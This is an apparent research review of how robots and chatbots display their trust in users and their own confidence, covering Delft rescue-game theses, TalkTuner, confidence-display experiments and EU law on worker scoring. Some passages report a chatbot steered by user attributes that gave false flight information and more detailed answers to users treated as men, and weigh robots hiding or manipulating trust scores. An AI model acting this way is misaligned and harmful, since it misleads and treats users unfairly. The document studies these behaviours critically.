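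The real-time plots, the version with the highest trust rating, also cast doubt on whether the reasons raised trust. Dumitrescu recorded mouse movements and found that some players used the hover text, which held the reasons, while others paid it little attention. The share of a player's mouse movements that fell on the plots had no significant correlation with trust or satisfaction. If reading the reasons raised trust, the players who explored the plots most should have trusted the robot more. The test is weak, because the group was small and a player can look at a plot without moving the mouse over it.

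The plots differed from the bars in other ways, such as showing the history of the robot's trust, and any of these differences might have helped.

### How many of the differences survive stricter tests

Six versions make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on three measures takes 45 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about two of those would look significant even if no version had any effect. Centeio Jorge and colleagues first ran an overall test on each measure, which gives some protection against false positives, but they do not mention correcting the pairwise tests for multiple comparisons.

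They found 11 significant differences, far more than two, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. To identify the most secure ones, we can correct for the five comparisons with the baseline on each measure by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Going by the published significance levels, seven of the 11 meet it. The four that don't are trust with either kind of summary, satisfaction with the graphical summaries, and the competence belief with the bars, which is borderline.

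Correcting for all 15 pairs lowers the significance threshold to about 0.003. Based on the published test statistics, three differences still pass: higher trust with the real-time plots, higher satisfaction with text in the chat, and higher satisfaction with text in summaries. The correction is strict, so a difference that fails it may still be real. There is solid evidence that some displays raised the ratings, but much weaker evidence about which ones.

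Four of the five theses report significantly higher trust than baseline, and all five report higher satisfaction. The students almost certainly shared their baseline players, though, so these results are weaker confirmation than five independent studies would be. The full data file, *Artificial Trust Communication in a 2D grid-world Collaborative Search and Rescue Scenario* (2025), has 140 rows. The theses analysed 112 players who received trust information, which leaves 28 for the baseline, the same number that Loghin used. If those 28 players gave unusually low ratings, all five displays would look better than they were.

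### Different designers, players and laptops

The students recruited people they knew, and most of the 120 players were between 18 and 24. Eighty-nine had a background related to computer science, which may make them more comfortable than rescue workers with charts of a robot's beliefs. Players may also have rated the design generously because they knew the student who made it.

The players' backgrounds also varied between the displays. In Loghin's thesis, 82 percent of the people with text summaries had studied computer science, compared with half of the baseline group. In Marossi's, 13 of the 40 people across both groups had. A difference in results between two displays could therefore come from the different circles of friends who used them.

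The laptops are a bigger problem because the game lagged on Windows. Everyone with bars played on Windows, while everyone with real-time plots, chat messages or text summaries played on a MacBook. The baseline group used both. Any difference between the bars and those three other versions could therefore be partly due to the lag. One of the trust statements is "RescueBot is efficient and works very quickly", and a player on a lagging laptop has less reason to agree with it.

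Lag on the Windows laptops may have lowered the ratings for the bars, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. The study had 44 Windows users, 20 of whom saw the bars. If the baseline players came from the shared pool, which had ten Windows users, at least 14 of the 20 people who saw graphical summaries must also have used Windows. That group still reported significantly more trust and satisfaction than the baseline group.

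Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that their versions were hard to compare because each differed from the others in several ways at once. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether text works better than graphics, or real-time information better than summaries. The same caution should apply to their conclusion about reasons, since only one version lacked them. The effect of leaving reasons out can't be separated from the effects of anything else peculiar to Uleia's bars or to the people who tested them.

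### Why the robot thought better of the players

The results for the competence belief differed from those of the questionnaires. The belief was significantly higher than baseline with chat messages, graphical summaries and bars, but not with real-time plots or text summaries. Reasons were evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to raise it.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that the displays improved players' performance, or that players used them to decide how to behave. The second explanation fits the evidence better. The belief goes up when players take actions the robot rewards, some of which require only a button press. A player who sees the searching bar rise after announcing a search may learn to announce searches without getting better at searching.

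In the joint data, the displays had no significant effect on three direct measures of teamwork: how often players accepted the robot's proposals, how many messages they sent and how much they worked with the robot. The rate of players' actions did differ, but the researchers discarded this measure because it also varied with the laptop used and players' age, education and gaming experience.

The theses report similar results. Marossi's players with graphical summaries earned a higher overall trust score from the robot, 0.86 against 0.76. They rescued slightly fewer of the six victims, about 4.9 against 5.4, but this difference was not significant. Dumitrescu found that people with plots sent more messages, about 2.9 a minute compared with 2.5, but were no more likely to accept the robot's proposals.

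Loghin's results are the most encouraging. All 28 of his players with text summaries rescued all six victims, while the baseline group rescued about 5.5 on average, a significant difference. One player liked the red text because "I could see exactly what I did wrong quickly". But the players with summaries all used MacBooks, while ten of the 28 baseline players used Windows laptops, and Loghin says this may have caused the difference.

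People who were shown reasons said they trusted the robot more, but they did not accept its proposals measurably more often. RescueBot had the same abilities in every version, so differences in its abilities can't explain the higher ratings. Either the baseline players trusted it too little or the others trusted it too much, and the study can't show which.

### What the displays cost in time

Three of the theses report how long people played. Uleia's medians of 5,258.5 and 4,877.5 are in ticks, the game's unit of time, although she gives them as seconds, which would be too long for a ten-minute game. Ten ticks last about one second, and the table converts the figures.

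| Version | Laptops | Play time with the display | Baseline play time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time bars | Windows | 526 seconds | 488 seconds |
| Graphical summaries | probably mostly Windows | 527 seconds | 480 seconds |
| Text summaries | MacBooks | 451 seconds | 481 seconds |

The figures for the bars are medians and the others are averages. The first two differences are significant, and the third narrowly misses.

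In Marossi's table, people with graphical summaries played for 47 seconds longer than people without them (5,271 ticks compared with 4,798). This excludes the time they spent reading the summaries, because the clock stopped while they read. Marossi nevertheless writes that they spent less time in the game, and gives the stopped clock as the reason.

Uleia suggests that missions with bars may have been slower because the extra information took more attention or because the Windows laptops slowed people down. The three theses together point to the laptops. Play took longer in the two groups that used mainly Windows and was, if anything, shorter in the group on MacBooks, which had by far the most to read. If reading about the robot's trust slowed people down during play, the text summaries should have slowed them down too, unless the pauses that came with the summaries prevented it.

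Nobody in the project measured workload, so it is unknown how much attention the displays required. The comments suggest that this varied with the person as well as the display. One of Dumitrescu's players found the hover text "hard to look" at, which she considers a possible sign of information overload. Another wrote that the plots "helped in having more confidence in the robot". In a real rescue, the most obvious problem would be the pauses, since stopping to read several pages about one's own performance would delay help to victims.

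### A test in which both groups got explanations

A master's thesis from Delft separates explaining the robot's behaviour from disclosing its trust, which the 2025 study combined. In *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, Guan (2024) had 40 people play a similar rescue game with eight victims and a seven-minute limit. Both groups received messages about the robot's situation and the options for what to do next. One group's messages also covered the robot's trust in the player and how that trust affected its actions.

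The robot in this game kept a single trust value for the player between 0 and 1, starting at 0.7. The value rose by 0.05 when the player replied promptly to a request for help and fell by 0.1 when the player ignored one. Without new evidence, it drifted back towards 0.5. Below 0.3, the robot did everything it could by itself. Above 0.7, it expected the player's help and lowered its trust if the player didn't provide it. Players could therefore see the consequences of their behaviour, which should have made information about trust useful.

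Guan nevertheless found no significant difference between the groups in trust, satisfaction with the explanations or team performance. People who were more satisfied with the explanations trusted the robot more, regardless of group. This correlation may mean that good explanations build trust, or that people who like a robot rate everything about it highly.

The thesis describes the control group's messages in two conflicting ways. According to the abstract and the account of the message design, the messages did not mention trust at all. According to an earlier passage, they reported changes in trust without the reasons for them. If the first description is correct, the experiment found no benefit from adding trust information to an already informative robot. If the second is correct, the experiment directly compared numbers with and without reasons, and the reasons made no detectable difference.

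With twenty people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result suggests another reading of the 2025 study. In that study, the baseline robot announced what it was doing but didn't report its trust or explain how it judged the player, and the versions that gave reasons also said the most. Players may have liked getting any explanation at all, and might have been just as pleased if the robot had explained the route it chose or the time it needed to clear a tree.

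### Choosing between the displays

The most defensible design from this study is a short chat message when the robot's trust changes for a reason the player can act on. The real-time text version is the only one that passes the 0.01 threshold on trust, satisfaction and the competence belief. It needs no extra panel and doesn't stop the mission. It hasn't been shown to be better than the other displays, and everyone who used it had a laptop that ran smoothly, so its convenience is as good a reason to choose it as its ratings.

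Bars are a reasonable option for someone who wants to check the robot's estimates at a glance. The study gives no good reason to remove them or to assume that they fail without text. A designer could add chat messages, so that players see the current estimate in the bars and read what changed it in the chat. None of the study's six versions included this combination.

Some players will never look at hover text, so it is suitable only for details they can safely miss, such as the history of an old estimate.

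Reasons need checking as carefully as the numbers. The designer can replay recorded missions and compare each message with the event that triggered it, including rare events such as a player agreeing to help and then getting stuck in the flooded area. If the robot tells that player they never answered, the player will know the message is wrong and have little reason to believe the next one.

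## Showing people that the agent doubts them

A low score affects the player more than a high one, because the robot starts working around the player instead of continuing to ask for help. *Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) describes very low trustworthiness as a critical point, at which the agent has to help the person or find someone else for the job. People are also most likely to resent or dispute a low score.

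The rescue experiments produced hardly any such scores, so the robot's messages were mainly positive. The good ratings for the Delft displays therefore don't show how people react when an agent distrusts them. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call for research on this question, and give the example of an artificial co-pilot that correctly judges the human pilot unable to fly in fog and calls for help, while the pilot firmly disagrees.

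*Feedback from AI Team Members* (2026) reports a more relevant online study, in which 511 people responded to scenarios where a human or AI teammate gave them feedback on their trustworthiness. People who received inaccurate feedback considered themselves less trustworthy than people who received accurate feedback did. Their trust in the teammate did not depend on whether it was a human or an AI. People may react differently at work, but the result suggests that a wrong score can affect how people see themselves as well as how they see the machine.

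### When a robot relies on a person's judgement

In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) tested how people respond when a robot's behaviour signals trust in them. Half of the 50 participants briefly met iCub, a humanoid robot that waved, followed their faces with its eyes and said it was ready to play. They then did the task in another room, believing iCub was doing it too. The other half believed their partner was a computer. The same program produced the partner's answers in both groups.

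In each round, two red dots flashed on a line, and participants tapped a third point to reproduce the distance between the dots. They then saw their partner's estimate and chose a final answer anywhere between that estimate and their own. The partner was more accurate than every participant, but nobody received feedback on accuracy. On average, people moved 35 percent of the way towards the robot's estimate and 26 percent of the way towards the computer's.

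In the next stage, the partner made the final choice in every other round. In one block it moved an average of 64 percent of the way towards the participant's estimate, which signalled high trust, and in another it moved only 18 percent. The table shows how participants' behaviour changed from the previous stage, in percentage points. Error is how far their own first estimate was from the true distance, as a share of that distance.

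| Partner's behaviour | Change in error | Change in how far people followed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, high trust | 2 points lower | 3 points higher |
| Computer, low trust | 2 points lower | 4 points higher |
| Robot, high trust | 2 points higher | no significant change |
| Robot, low trust | no significant change | no significant change |

People working with the computer learned from its estimates, while people working with the trusting robot got worse. Zonca and colleagues conclude that participants took the robot's reliance on them as a sign that it was incompetent. Yet they followed it as much as before, perhaps because they didn't want to reveal their doubts to a partner that had followed them.

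To test this explanation, the researchers told participants that the experiment would end after 11 more decisions of their own. People then followed the robot 3.4 points less, a significant drop, and the computer 1.6 points less, which was not significant. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (Zonca and Sciutti, 2021) summarizes the work as showing that people hide their distrust from a robot they expect to deal with again. The full paper makes a weaker claim, because the two drops did not differ significantly from each other. Participants also did not follow the trusting robot more than the distrustful one, although earlier studies had found this kind of reciprocity between people.

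The results suggest that undeserved high scores are a risk in a trust display. A player who has searched badly and sees the searching bar rise has a reason to doubt the robot's judgement. The low-trust robot mostly ignored people's estimates and lost no measurable influence by doing so. This is mildly encouraging for showing doubt, but that robot never gave an opinion of the person, and participants saw only where it placed its final answer.

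### A dashboard of what a chatbot assumes about its user

Some chatbot users have seen estimates of themselves that were wrong or unwelcome. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes TalkTuner, which uses probes to estimate a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open chatbot model. Like a trust score, these estimates can change how the system treats the person.

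A panel beside the chat shows the most likely value for each attribute, with a percentage. It updates as the conversation goes on. All four attributes start as "unknown". Users can click an arrow to set an attribute to 100 or 0 percent. The software then shifts the model's activations to match and generates a new answer.

These controls had large effects. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

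Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel's inferences about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. Over all turns, they were right 70 percent of the time for men and 59 percent for women. One woman felt "a little offended" at not being understood. Five participants said it was uncomfortable to see the inferences, and seven worried about privacy.

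Participants still wanted to see what the chatbot assumed about them, rating this wish 6.1 out of 7 on average, and they wanted the controls almost as much. Most were students or researchers, who may be unusually curious about such a system.

The panel was sometimes useful even when it was wrong about the user. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. Similarly, a low trust bar for searching can accurately show the robot's estimate even if the player searches well. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the panel's accuracy. Some lost trust when they experimented with the controls, and three noticed that they got more detailed answers when the chatbot treated them as men.

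*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) examines which inferences bother people. Software drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. The users rated their comfort with 215 of these inferences at an average of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising averaged only 1.7.

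About one inference in ten was both wrong and uncomfortable. For example, the software inferred a habit from one user's single request. RescueBot can make a similar mistake, because it lowers both of its beliefs about a player by 0.4 after one missed critical rescue. But participants in this study knew the inferences had no consequences for them, whereas a player RescueBot distrusts loses a partner for some jobs.

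Other researchers have used similar displays to show the chatbot's own traits instead of the user's. In *Neural Transparency*, people misjudged 11 of 15 traits when predicting a chatbot's behavior. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a live version with 246 people, who chatted for ten minutes and then rated the chatbot on six traits. Their ratings were closer to the model's internal scores if they had seen a display, and closer still if the display had updated during the chat. Both effects were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

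That study measured the accuracy of people's ratings against the internal scores that the display was based on. One participant read the chatbot's supportive replies and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal score for empathy was negative throughout, so the rating counted as a large error, although it may have described the replies correctly. The experiment shows that people can follow a live display of internal scores, but it is weaker evidence that they understand the chatbot better.

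### Working to the score

A visible score may lead people to do a task better, or only to do more of whatever raises the score. In the rescue game, announcing a search adds at least 0.2 to both searching beliefs, so five announcements can raise both from 0 to the maximum of 1. The version with chat messages made this easy to discover, because the robot replied, "My trust in you regarding searching has increased."

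Announcements are useful if the player then searches the area, because the robot can go elsewhere. But suppose a player announces a search of area 7 just to earn points, then goes to area 3. The robot now trusts the player to search and stays out of area 7, so both partners may miss a victim there. A false announcement can do more damage when the player's score is higher.

The rise in measured competence in the 2025 study could reflect better teamwork or only players collecting points. To tell the two apart, a designer needs a measure that doesn't affect the score. For searching, the game can log how many of the announced rooms the player searched. The table gives three invented examples, which count only the points for announcements.

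| Player | Searches announced | Announced rooms searched | Searching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no score | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Sees the score and searches more | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Sees the score and collects points | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The last two players have the same score, but only one has searched more rooms. A player who starts announcing searches they would have made anyway has also improved, because the robot can use the information. The designer should therefore also look at the total number of rooms searched and victims found.

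It also helps to compare how players with the same score behave with and without the display. Suppose that without the display, players with a score of 1 search 95 percent of the rooms they announce, but with it they search only 60 percent. The display has then made the score a worse guide to behaviour, and percentages that the designer calculated from players without a display will be too high for players who have one.

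The simplest remedy is to give the points only after the robot has confirmed the search. Loghin's scoring partly did this for reports of victims. Checking every room would waste the time that announcements are supposed to save, so the robot could check a few at random and take away more points for a false announcement than a true one earns.

### Showing, softening or withholding doubt

The best argument for showing distrust is that people will see it in the robot's behaviour anyway, but without knowing the reason. A player who knows that two missed rescues lowered the estimate can come next time or explain what happened. The pilot in the fog also needs to know that the co-pilot has called for help, or the two may work against each other.

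Zonca and Sciutti make a different argument about robots that assist people in need. If a patient refuses to trust the robot, it could withdraw its own trust to signal that the patient has broken a social norm, which might encourage the patient to cooperate. They acknowledge that this could seem antisocial and upset people. If the robot lowers its score to influence a patient, the score also no longer predicts what the patient can or will do. Zonca and Sciutti also warn against the opposite mistake of giving patients more freedom than is safe because those patients trust the robot.

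Designers can soften a message without changing the trust estimate. The Delft message beginning "Since you lied" accuses the player of intending to deceive, which the robot can't observe, and the player may have just pressed the wrong button. "I found no victim in area 4, so I will check your other reports" gives the same facts and includes what the robot will do next.

A robot can also take some of the blame. Zonca and Sciutti cite a 2021 study in which people were more willing to trust and work with a robot that blamed itself for joint failures. Accepting blame is honest only if the robot contributed to the failure, for instance by asking for help from the far side of the map. Raising the displayed score to spare the player's feelings would deceive the player, who would wait for requests that never came.

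Withholding a low trust estimate makes most sense when the robot has little evidence or the player has no time to respond. If the robot trusts by default early in the mission, a low estimate may have no effect yet, and showing it could hurt the player over one accidental button press. Later, a player carrying a victim can't do much about a falling score.

Hiding the trust estimate from people is harder to defend once the robot acts on it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues mention that hiding information, or even deception, might improve the relationship, but they consider it ethically problematic. They also accept that open distrust could damage teamwork, and leave this conflict unresolved.

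A reasonable compromise is to announce each decision that results from distrust, in neutral words and with the event that caused it. The display can hold back the score until the player asks for it or the mission ends, and can leave out any estimate that affects nothing. This is a judgement, since the Delft experiments didn't compare these options.

### Letting people contest a score

TalkTuner lets users completely overrule the chatbot's estimates about them, which is sensible for facts such as gender, where users are the better source. Players shouldn't be able to set their own trust scores this way, because an unreliable player could choose 100 percent. But players have information the robot lacks about the events behind the score, such as whether they were stuck in the water.

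The display should list the event behind each drop in trust, with a button to dispute it. Suppose the robot's belief in a player's competence has fallen from 0.2 to -0.2 because the player missed a rescue. If the player reports that they were stuck, the robot could restore the 0.4 for the rest of the mission, and a person could check the log afterwards. Players might dispute every drop, so the robot could stop automatically restoring trust for anyone whose earlier disputes turned out to be false.

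*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes something similar for chatbots. Its imagined application, Latent Mirror, would let users trace an inference to the passages it was based on and then change the inference. For example, a user might find that the model had inferred a chronic illness from a symptom they mentioned once.

People may also object to a correct estimate because of who can see it. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with the chatbot company using an inference at 3.75 out of 5, and their comfort with advertisers using it at 2.6. A rescue worker might similarly accept a robot using a score to divide up jobs, but object to a manager using it to decide on promotions. A dispute button can't prevent that use, so the employer needs to limit who can see the score and what they may use it for.

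### What EU law requires when employers score workers

Workers in the European Union already have some legal rights over such scores and will gain more. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Law | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Access to personal data, correction of errors, and limits on fully automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
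| AI Act, banned practices | A ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data such as face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Platform Work Directive | Explanation and human review of important automated decisions about platform workers, such as couriers | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight, record-keeping and notice to workers | 2 December 2027 |

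The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated predictions of a person's performance at work, reliability or behaviour, and a trust score fits that description well. Workers can generally ask for a copy of such data under Article 15, so leaving a score off the display may not keep it secret. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected, which is easier to do for a wrongly recorded event than for a prediction. This is another reason to store the events.

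Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their side and contest the decision. A robot's decision to clear stones alone would hardly be covered, but software's decision to cut a worker's shifts because of a low score probably would be.

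An employer can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve each decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so employers should check the current wording.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes some systems that allocate tasks or monitor performance at work, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* explains. An agent that stops giving someone rescue jobs because of their past behaviour could fall into both categories. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).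 For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay creates uncertainty about Article 86 of the AI Act, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so a worker may find it difficult to use Article 86 before December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for challenging a trust score.

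## Whether showing the agent's confidence in itself improves decisions

People can dispute a score about themselves because they know what they did, but they have to decide whether to act on an agent's estimate of its own chances without an easy way to check it. A player with forty seconds left might see that the robot estimates a 70 percent chance of clearing a tree. Showing that number is worthwhile only if the player makes a better choice with it than without it. Researchers have tested such displays on pilots, hospital staff, trivia experts and thousands of chatbot users, with conflicting results.

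### Experiments in which it helped

The clearest success comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006) describes an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with an automated aid that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half had a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. McGuirl and Sarter reasoned that an overall figure doesn't help people decide whether to follow the advice in a particular case.

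The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. If their first response to the ice wasn't working, they were also more likely to reverse it. This suggests that the display helped because low confidence from the aid gave pilots a reason to act on how they saw the aircraft responding.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested a robot that reported its confidence only before it set off. In the online study, 155 people guided a simulated robot across a mostly unseen map. They could let it drive itself, steer it or abort the task. Debris threw the robot off course when it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. In some tasks, the robot first described its confidence with one of five phrases, from "very bad" to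 "very good", based on 100 simulated runs of the same map.

Teams lost the robot significantly less often when they had these reports. People also steered more when the robot's confidence was low and let it drive more when its confidence was high. The reports did not significantly raise people's trust in the robot, but better driving raised it a great deal.

People with reports lost fewer robots, but they also aborted more often, so fewer losses did not simply mean more arrivals. Aborting could be sensible under the pay rules. Each task began with 5 points, and people lost all 5 if the robot hit a crater, 3 if they aborted and 0.1 for each manual move. Aborting therefore left 2 points, more than letting the robot drive would earn on average if its chance of arriving was below 40 percent. A confidence report can improve a decision even for someone who drives no better than the robot, because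 they can use it to decide not to start.

Some robots gave random reports, and people tended to follow those too. The informed reports may also have misled some people, because half the robots drove erratically while the simulations behind the reports appear to have assumed good driving. Conlon and colleagues warn that on a long task, a report made before the start soon goes out of date. The pilots' updated display avoided this problem.

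*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an image classifier that both labelled 80 percent of the images correctly but calculated their confidence differently. One used the probability of its chosen label, and the other used an additional network trained to predict whether the label was right. Each person worked through 50 images with each version. They had five seconds to decide whether to label an image themselves, seeing only the image and the message "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance". The classifier's label and confidence score appeared afterwards.

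| Average per 50 images, first round | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Person took over when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Person let a wrong label stand | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

People also reported about 34 percent more trust in the version with trained self-assessment. A second round with a different rule for requesting help gave similar results, but the difference in trust grew to 52 percent.

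The images showed clear objects such as cats and ships, so people could correct nearly any error they knew about. The classifier made ten errors in 50 images, and better requests for help raised the number that people caught from about five to nearly eight. Each round had only eight participants, all of them engineers or scientists at the company that developed the system and has applied for a patent on it. The experiment tested requests for help, so it doesn't show whether people would have done as well by reading a confidence score and deciding for themselves.

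### More use and more agreement, but no better answers

Warmsley and colleagues modelled their task on an earlier experiment by Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), which had found no such benefit. In that experiment, 74 people, mostly students, checked a classifier's labels for 160 images. Half the labels were wrong, and half the images were cropped and blurred. Everyone used four screens in turn. One showed no confidence information, and the other three showed it as a colour, a percentage or a bar graph of the five most likely labels.

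Showing confidence information did not significantly change average trust, which was 44.7 out of 100 without it and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it. Yet only 7 percent of people preferred the screen without confidence information. Half preferred the bar graph, which took the longest to use, at 19.2 seconds per image compared with 16.4 for the screen without confidence information.

The classifier was wrong half the time, so the displays' failure to raise trust is not a flaw in itself. A more useful test is whether people got better at telling right labels from wrong ones. With blurred images, they accepted 60 percent of the right labels and 31 percent of the wrong ones. A helpful display would have widened that gap, but the researchers found no sign that any of the three displays did.

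*The effect of displaying system confidence information* (Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn, 2016) reports another experiment, in which people used an autonomous system more when it displayed its confidence. According to Ingram and colleagues, the system read documents, and people accepted its decisions more often when its confidence was "very high" than when it was "medium" or "low". That is the right response if the system was more accurate when it was more confident. But greater use doesn't show that people used the system in the right cases.

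*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) measured the decisions themselves. Participants read short profiles of American adults and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 profiles without help, they judged another 20 under one of five conditions. The AI's advice was right 70 percent of the time. The table gives the results for the 289 participants in the analysis.

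| Help with the last 20 profiles | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| AI's advice and confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's advice, with its chance and the person's chance of being right | 75.8% |
| AI's advice, but the person answers first if they are likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| AI's advice and reasons, with the advice hidden if the person is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing the AI's confidence did not change accuracy. People who saw it agreed with correct advice more often than people without help did, but they also agreed with wrong advice more often, and the two effects cancelled out.

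The other three conditions used an estimate of the person's own chance of being right. Software inferred each person's decision rules from their first 20 answers, let the person correct them, and estimated how well the corrected rules would do on similar profiles. This estimate is a competence belief, so the display in the third row of the table is close to showing artificial trust beside machine self-confidence.

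The improvement was small, less than one extra right answer in 20. Only the condition in which people sometimes answered first was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone. The other two conditions narrowly missed significance. The estimates of people's ability were also rough, with a correlation of 0.48 with their actual accuracy in an earlier test. Still, people given these estimates were less inclined to follow wrong advice. One participant said that seeing a higher value for herself than for the AI "confirmed my opinion".

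### Handing over the doubtful cases

The same kind of display can help one person and harm another. Suppose a rescue robot sorts 100 camera images into "critical injury", "mild injury" and "no victim". It has high confidence in 70 of its answers and gets 63 of those right. It has low confidence in the other 30 and gets 17 right, for a total of 80. If the player leaves the 70 to the robot and judges the other 30 alone, the total improves if the player gets more than 17 of them right and drops if the player gets fewer.

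| Who judges the 30 doubtful images | Right on the 70 | Right on the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 63 | 17 | 80 |
| Player who gets 65% of them right | 63 | 19.5 | 82.5 |
| Player who gets 40% of them right | 63 | 12 | 75 |

The robot gets about 57 percent of the doubtful images right, so taking them over helps only if the player is more accurate. A player who has heard a neighbour describe the victims may well be, but one who sees only the same smoky pictures may do no better than the robot, or even worse.

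A player's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will complement the robot. Suppose the first player gets 65 percent of both the clear and the doubtful images right, for a total of 65 out of 100. The second gets 90 percent of the clear images and 40 percent of the doubtful ones right, for a total of 75. The first player is still the better partner for this robot, because the robot already handles the clear images well and the first player is right more often on the doubtful ones.

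The robot's confidence also has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the robot is still right on 80 images but assigns high and low confidence at random. It gets about 56 of the 70 high-confidence images right and 24 of the 30 low-confidence ones. If the first player takes over the 30, the total falls to 56 + 19.5 = 75.5. This player raised the total by 2.5 with an informative display but now lowers it by 4.5, because most of the answers they replace were right.

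A finer confidence scale can sometimes help when handing every doubtful image to the player wouldn't improve the score. Suppose the robot is right on 4 of its 10 least certain images and 13 of the other 20 doubtful ones. A player who gets 55 percent right would average 16.5 on all 30, slightly below the robot's 17. If the player takes only the 10 least certain, they average 5.5 right instead of the robot's 4, which raises the total from 80 to 81.5. The display needs to show at least three levels of confidence for the player to pick out those 10.

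These totals assume that the player can take over, which isn't true of trees in the rescue game. Seeing a low chance of clearing a tree can still help a player who can choose another victim or route, just as participants in Conlon and colleagues' study could abort. If the player has no alternative, the number can't change the decision.

### Confidence that doesn't pick out the errors

Warmsley and colleagues think Ingram and colleagues probably found no benefit because the earlier classifier used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence. Warmsley and colleagues' own comparison supports this explanation, because people did worse with a classifier whose confidence was calculated in the same way. The explanation remains uncertain because the two experiments also differed in their images, their error rates and what people saw before deciding.

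*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the explanation more directly. In the study, 210 people judged recordings of a puzzle game in which a human describes a piece and an AI finds and places it. The human can't see the AI's board, so an answer such as "I placed the pink piece" doesn't reveal whether the AI chose the right pink piece. Participants decided whether to accept each move or intervene, for example by undoing it or asking the AI to check.

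The researchers changed the AI's messages but not its moves. One group saw the original messages, and another also read a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups read the same descriptions, some with expressions of doubt added. One of these groups saw doubt about roughly half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, while the other saw it wherever the AI's own estimates were uncertain. The last column below combines the acceptance rates, taking into account that only about 36 percent of the moves were right.

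| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With description, doubt on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With description, doubt from the AI's estimates | 60% | 50% | 54% |

Showing doubt in the right places made people much better at catching errors. It helped about as much as letting another group see the board, although no real agent could place its doubts so accurately. When the doubt came from the AI's own estimates, people accepted fewer wrong moves but also fewer right ones. Their results differed only slightly, and not significantly, from those of people who had only the description.

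The AI's estimates were nearly useless for finding errors in these games. Of the moves marked as doubtful, 69 percent were wrong, compared with 64 percent of all moves. The researchers found one cause in a separate test. When they filled the board with pieces similar to the target, the AI's error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent, but its uncertainty hardly changed. It tended to settle on one of the similar pieces with almost as much confidence as it had in the right one. A rescue robot that confuses two similar rooms could make the same kind of confident mistake.

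In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, starting an AI's answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with it less often and answer more accurately, although they still followed some of its wrong answers.

Another problem is that when a screen shows confidence from more than one source, the most confident source may be wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team gave an answer, saw two agents' answers with their confidence and reasons, and then made a final choice. When the teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent.

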